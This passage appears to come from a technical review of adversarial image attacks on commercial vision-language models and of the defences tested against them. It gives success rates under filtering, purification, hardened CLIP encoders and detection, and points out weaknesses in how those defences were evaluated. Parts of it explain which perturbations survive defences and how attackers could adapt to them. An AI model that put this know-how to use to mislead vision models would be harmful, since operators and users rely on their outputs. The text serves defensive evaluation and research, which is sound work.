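However, the targets were the same everyday pictures as in the main tests. If a model describes an X-ray as a dog on a beach, a doctor will see at once that something is wrong. Making the model report disease in a healthy lung would be more dangerous, but it would require a small, medically specific change, and CLIP's features may not represent that difference well. The high success rates on X-rays are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would work.

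*Pushing the Frontier* tested whether people could spot images altered by M-Attack-V2 by showing them 25 clean and 25 perturbed images in random order. At a budget of 16, the budget for most of the published success rates, they correctly identified 42% of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. These people knew that some images had been altered, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer. A careful reviewer would still catch a substantial share at a budget of 16, but many systems process images automatically, with no person to notice the changes.

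The rates are also averages over pictures that the researchers paired at random, so they could be too low for some uses and too high for others. A real attacker could choose both pictures, and *Pushing the Frontier* found that successful attacks tended to have simple targets with the subject near the centre. The attacker might also need only one success. But someone who wants to change how a model describes a particular document or photograph can't choose the source image freely.

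## Image processing and hardened encoders as defences

The attacks change each colour value by at most 16 levels, so an operator might remove the perturbation by altering the image again before it reaches the encoder. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) calls this a training-free defence. The alternatives are to retrain the encoder on perturbed images or adapt the model to each input as it arrives.

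JPEG compression barely lowers the success rate of the newer attacks. A median filter lowers it more, and heavy purification by an image generator stops nearly all of them but may redraw much of the picture. Retrained encoders resist small perturbations but lose much of their accuracy on clean images, and the published tests suggest that most would fail at a perturbation budget of 16. Many of these results come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence, so they probably overstate the protection.

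### What each kind of processing removes

An averaging filter replaces each colour value with the mean of its neighbourhood, for example 3 by 3 pixels. This weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. If a perturbation alternates between +16 and −16 in stripes two pixels wide, the filter shrinks the changes to about 5 levels. If the perturbation raises every value in a block ten pixels wide by 16, the filter leaves the +16 change intact inside the block. Gaussian blur gives closer pixels more weight, and a common 3-by-3 version reduces the changes in the striped pattern to 8 levels.

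A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood instead of the mean. It scrambles fine patterns more than it fades them. On a flat grey area where each pixel has moved by +16 or −16 at random, a 3-by-3 median filter would keep the changes at full size but flip the sign of about 36% of them.

JPEG compression splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of cosine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. At quality 75, with the usual table for brightness, it rounds the coarsest waves to multiples of 5 to 8 and the finest one to a multiple of 50. If M-Attack's changes were random noise of the same overall size, they would typically shift the strength of each wave by 9 or less. In a smooth area, rounding would then remove nearly all of the change to the finest wave but leave much of the change to the coarse ones.

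Reducing the colour depth to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart, so a value of 100 becomes 102. If the attack had raised the value to 106, it would still become 102, and the change would vanish. But a value raised to 116 would become 119, and the change would grow from 16 to 17.

ComDefend (Jia et al., 2019) uses one neural network to compress the image into a code and another to rebuild the image from that code. The code can't hold every detail, so the networks tend to lose fine patterns that are rare in ordinary pictures.

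Purification goes further, aiming to weaken or remove a perturbation before the model processes the image (*CoDefend*, 2025). DiffPure, a well-known version, adds random noise to the image, then reconstructs it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The noise masks the perturbation, and the generator fills in what a natural image would probably contain. With the most common noise schedule, 25 steps would add noise of about 12 levels and 75 steps about 33. M-Attack-V2's changes, measured in the same way, are about 11 levels. The 75-step setting therefore masks the perturbation, along with much of the image's fine detail.

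### FOA-Attack under five defences

In the FOA-Attack paper, Jia and colleagues processed the finished adversarial images and then showed them to the victim models. These are the success rates on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.5:

| Processing | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 81% |
| JPEG | 60% | 75% |
| Gaussian blur | 57% | 72% |
| Median filter | 39% | 59% |
| Averaging filter | 38% | 59% |
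| ComDefend | 35% | 61% |

The rates without processing come from the paper's ablation on 100 images. The other rates are all whole percentages, which suggests they also come from 100 images. Jia and colleagues don't give the filter sizes or the JPEG quality, so how the defences rank may depend on these settings.

The paper's text and table differ on the results under ComDefend. In a sentence about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the text puts M-Attack's rate below 10% on closed-source models, but the table lists 35% and 37% for those two. Only the rates on Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, 2% and 5%, are below 10%. The text also lists FOA-Attack's rate on GPT-4.1 as 55%, while the table has 63%. In the table, FOA-Attack leads M-Attack by 26 points on GPT-4o, about half the lead implied by the text.

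The results on Claude 3.5 are harder to explain. Gaussian blur cut FOA-Attack's success rate from 16% to 3%, while JPEG compression cut it only to 14%. Attacks on this model depended on surrogates with 32-pixel patches, and Li and colleagues concluded that Claude responds to coarse structure. Coarse patterns should survive a blur better than fine ones, so the blur result counts against that conclusion. But FOA-Attack rarely succeeded on Claude 3.5 even without a defence, and its few successes may have been marginal enough for a slight weakening to undo them.

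### Newer attacks and stronger purification

Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA against JPEG compression at quality 75, 4-bit colour and a 3-by-3 median filter. They also tested it against total-variation minimisation, which looks for a similar picture with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels, and DISCO, a network that predicts each pixel afresh from its surroundings. The rates below are averages over six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model and a threshold of 0.5.

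| Processing | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| 4-bit colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

The median filter, which needs no training and very little computation, did about as well as the two learned defences.

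Jia and colleagues point out that IAU-FOA keeps its lead under every defence, but most of that lead comes from its higher success rate without a defence. The median filter divides IAU-FOA's odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 3.9, M-Attack-V2's by 3.4 and MPCAttack's by 3.6. JPEG compression divides them by 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3 respectively. By this measure, IAU-FOA is a stronger attack but no more resistant to either defence than the others, even though its recoloured copies were meant to help it survive image processing.

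By the same calculation, FOA-Attack withstood the defences better than M-Attack on GPT-4o. ComDefend divided M-Attack's odds of success by 5.0 and FOA-Attack's by 2.7, and FOA-Attack's odds also fell less under the other four defences. With 100 images per test, the difference could be due to chance.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* is the only one of these attack papers to test DiffPure. Its threshold is 0.3, so its rates aren't comparable with those above.

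| Processing | Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack | 91% | 34% | 76% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, 25 steps | M-Attack | 43% | 10% | 32% |
| DiffPure, 25 steps | M-Attack-V2 | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, 75 steps | M-Attack | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| DiffPure, 75 steps | M-Attack-V2 | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Without any defence, M-Attack-V2's success rates on these models were 99%, 67% and 97%, so JPEG made a clear difference only on Gemini. After 75 steps of DiffPure, its success rates were close to those of AnyAttack (3% to 7%). AnyAttack hardly worked on these models even with milder processing, so many of the remaining successes may be chance matches between unrelated descriptions.

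The paper notes that 75 steps nearly regenerate the image. This makes the low rates hard to interpret, because an attack also counts as a failure if purification makes the image unrecognisable. None of the three sets of results shows how well the victim models described clean photographs after the same processing. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that defences which transform images or add noise often lower accuracy on clean images. Comparing the description of each processed image with that of its clean source would show whether a defence restored the original content or only removed the target's.

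### Whether random crops help a perturbation survive

Local crop matching should produce perturbations that survive resizing and mild filtering. In most rounds, M-Attack enlarges a crop before the surrogates encode it, which interpolates between its pixels. If neighbouring columns of the perturbation alternate between +16 and −16, the interpolated change is zero halfway between two columns, and its average size over all positions is 8. These weak points move when the crop changes in the next round. A block ten pixels wide, by contrast, passes through almost unchanged. The gradient should therefore favour coarser patterns, which are also the ones that blurring and JPEG affect least.

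Averaging over ten crops may also help M-Attack-V2 survive filtering, because a pattern that works at many positions and scales should be less sensitive to the small distortions a filter introduces. But the argument for averaging in *Pushing the Frontier* covers only the crops used in the attack, not blur or compression.

No experiment in these papers isolates the effect of cropping on how well an attack survives a defence. M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 all use random crops, so comparing them under a defence doesn't show what cropping contributes. AttackVLM doesn't crop, and it succeeded on only 2% to 4% of images after JPEG compression. Its success rate on commercial models was about as low without JPEG, so there were almost no successes for compression to prevent.

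A better test would use an open victim model on which the attack works both with and without crops. Researchers could select the images on which both versions succeed and compare how often each version still succeeds after each filter. They could also measure how much of the similarity to the target remains on the surrogates after filtering, which would not require a victim model.

### Encoders trained on perturbed images

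Adversarial training tries to make the encoder itself less sensitive. At each step, it searches for the perturbation that does the most damage within a budget, then adjusts the encoder to resist it. For CLIP, the two standard methods are TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA uses labelled pictures and trains the encoder to match each perturbed picture with the text for its correct class. FARE needs no labels. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one, it solves:

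minimise over f: the average over x of the largest ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², where |δₖ| ≤ ε for every colour value k.

The new encoder has to give a perturbed image nearly the same feature that the original encoder gives the clean image. Because the features stay close to CLIP's, a model such as LLaVA can use the new encoder without having its language model retrained.

Both methods lower accuracy on clean images. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) compared them on nine image-classification datasets. These are the averages over all nine, under one of the attacks in the paper:

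| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| FARE | 46.6% | 18.9% |
| TeCoA | 33.9% | 20.6% |

FARE loses 13 points of accuracy on clean images and TeCoA almost 26, yet both get only about a fifth of the attacked images right. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes such losses to hardening CLIP through a short round of extra training, and proposes training on perturbed images from the start instead. The losses may also extend beyond standard test images, as *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests of natural variation in images.

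The protection also fades quickly beyond the budget used in training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a FARE encoder trained at a budget of 2. Its accuracy fell from 70.6% on clean images to 44.6% at a budget of 2 and 18.6% at 4. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tested FARE and TeCoA on Food101, a set of food photographs. At a budget of 1, FARE classified 12% of the pictures correctly and TeCoA 14%. Both classified less than 1% correctly at 4 and none at 16.

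The attacks usually use a budget of 16, far above the budgets used to train these encoders. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tests encoders at budgets of 4, 16 and 64. Its TeCoA model was trained at a budget of 1 and its FARE model at 4.

Hardened encoders look more useful inside a full vision-language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a hardened one and attacked both versions at a budget of 8. The average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 5.1 with ordinary CLIP and from 87.6 to 39.0 with the hardened encoder. The hardened version still answered most questions about the attacked images incorrectly, with an accuracy of 25.9% compared with 12.5% for CLIP.

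Newer training methods have brought modest gains at this budget. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that its method, DAFT, beat FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 on questions. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) focuses instead on the usual loss of performance on clean images, and claims that its method, R-Adapt, avoids most of it, including in LLaVA. R-Adapt makes the attention in the encoder's first layer less dependent on the input, a pattern the paper associates with robust models.

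These figures don't predict how well a hardened encoder would resist M-Attack or its successors. Tests of robust encoders usually let the attacker compute gradients through the hardened encoder, which is much easier than transferring a perturbation from ordinary CLIP. Most attacks in those tests are also untargeted, so they succeed more easily. A hardened encoder might therefore stop many transferred images at a budget of 16 even though a direct attack at that budget defeats it. Showing existing M-Attack images to LLaVA with and without a FARE encoder would test this.

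### Detecting attacks by comparing altered copies

A detector can use the same filters without restoring the picture. It has the model describe the original image and one or more filtered copies, then checks whether the descriptions agree. If the original image produces "a birthday cake" and a blurred copy produces "a harbour", something is probably wrong. Feature squeezing, published in 2018, applied this idea to image classifiers by comparing their predictions before and after steps such as smoothing and reducing colour depth. A detector can also compare the encoder's features, which avoids generating several captions.

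A median filter lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 60.5%, so at least 29% of its successes turned into failures. A detector could catch those by comparing the captions from before and after filtering. It might miss most of the others, because both captions would still match the target. Heavy purification would expose many more attacks, since 75 steps of DiffPure undid at least 92 of M-Attack-V2's 99 successes on GPT-4o, but it would probably also cause false alarms by changing the captions of many clean pictures.

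Large crops would be a poor choice of altered copy, probably for the same reason that zooming in didn't help o3.

False alarms matter because adversarial images are presumably rare. If one upload in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every adversarial image.

*VALD* (2026) tests a multi-stage detector for vision-language models on captioning, with 1,000 images from COCO and 100 from Flickr8k. It compares the captions produced under the defence with human captions of the clean images, so it measures whether the defence recovers the original content. One of its two attacks is MF-ii, the image-to-image version of AttackVLM. MF-ii almost never works on current commercial models, so detecting it wouldn't show that VALD can detect attacks based on local crops.

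### Whether the attacker could adapt

The success rates for FOA-Attack, IAU-FOA and M-Attack-V2 under defences all appear to come from perturbations computed without taking the defence into account. An attacker who knew about the defence could compute the perturbation to counter it and would probably do better, so the measured protection is closer to a best case for the defender.

Many test-time defences are limited by the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about them. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) states that, in its experiments, the attacker computes the perturbation on ordinary CLIP without knowing that a defence will follow. It says that three earlier defences share this assumption: TTC, which adds a counter-perturbation to the image; AOM, which adds noise; and R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompt for each image. The paper argues that the assumption is realistic because attackers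 can download the public model but may not know what an operator has added to it. That is reasonable for a first attempt on a closed service, but less convincing once the defence is widely known or the attacker can test many images.

ReACT-CLIP's own defence reached 76.3% accuracy on Food101 at an attack budget of 1 and 72.4% at 16, where the next best method reached 7.0%. Its accuracy on clean images was 81.7%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary CLIP. If the attack had targeted the complete system, a budget 16 times as large should have reduced accuracy much more. The small drop suggests that the attack targeted CLIP without the defence, which would make the result weaker evidence of robustness, although a very effective defence could produce the same pattern.

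Comparisons between defences need similar caution. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports that A-TPT, which adjusts the prompt for each image using many altered views, matched FARE's 40.3% accuracy on attacked images and scored 58.6% on clean ones, against FARE's 42.2%. A-TPT processes up to 64 views of each image, although in the paper's tests 16 worked about as well in less than a fifth of the time. Its advantage on clean images is useful whatever the attacker knows, but its equal score on attacked images is weaker evidence of equal robustness if the attacker could compute gradients through FARE's encoder and not through A-TPT's adjustment.

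Even an attack with full access to a hardened encoder can be a weak test of it. *PA-Attack* (2026) compared two attacks that use the victim's image encoder. With TeCoA in place, the COCO captioning score was apparently 43.9 under the older attack and 25.8 under the new one, so TeCoA would have looked considerably more robust if the paper had tested only the older attack. The gap was smaller with FARE, which apparently scored 51.1 under the older attack and 47.5 under the new one.
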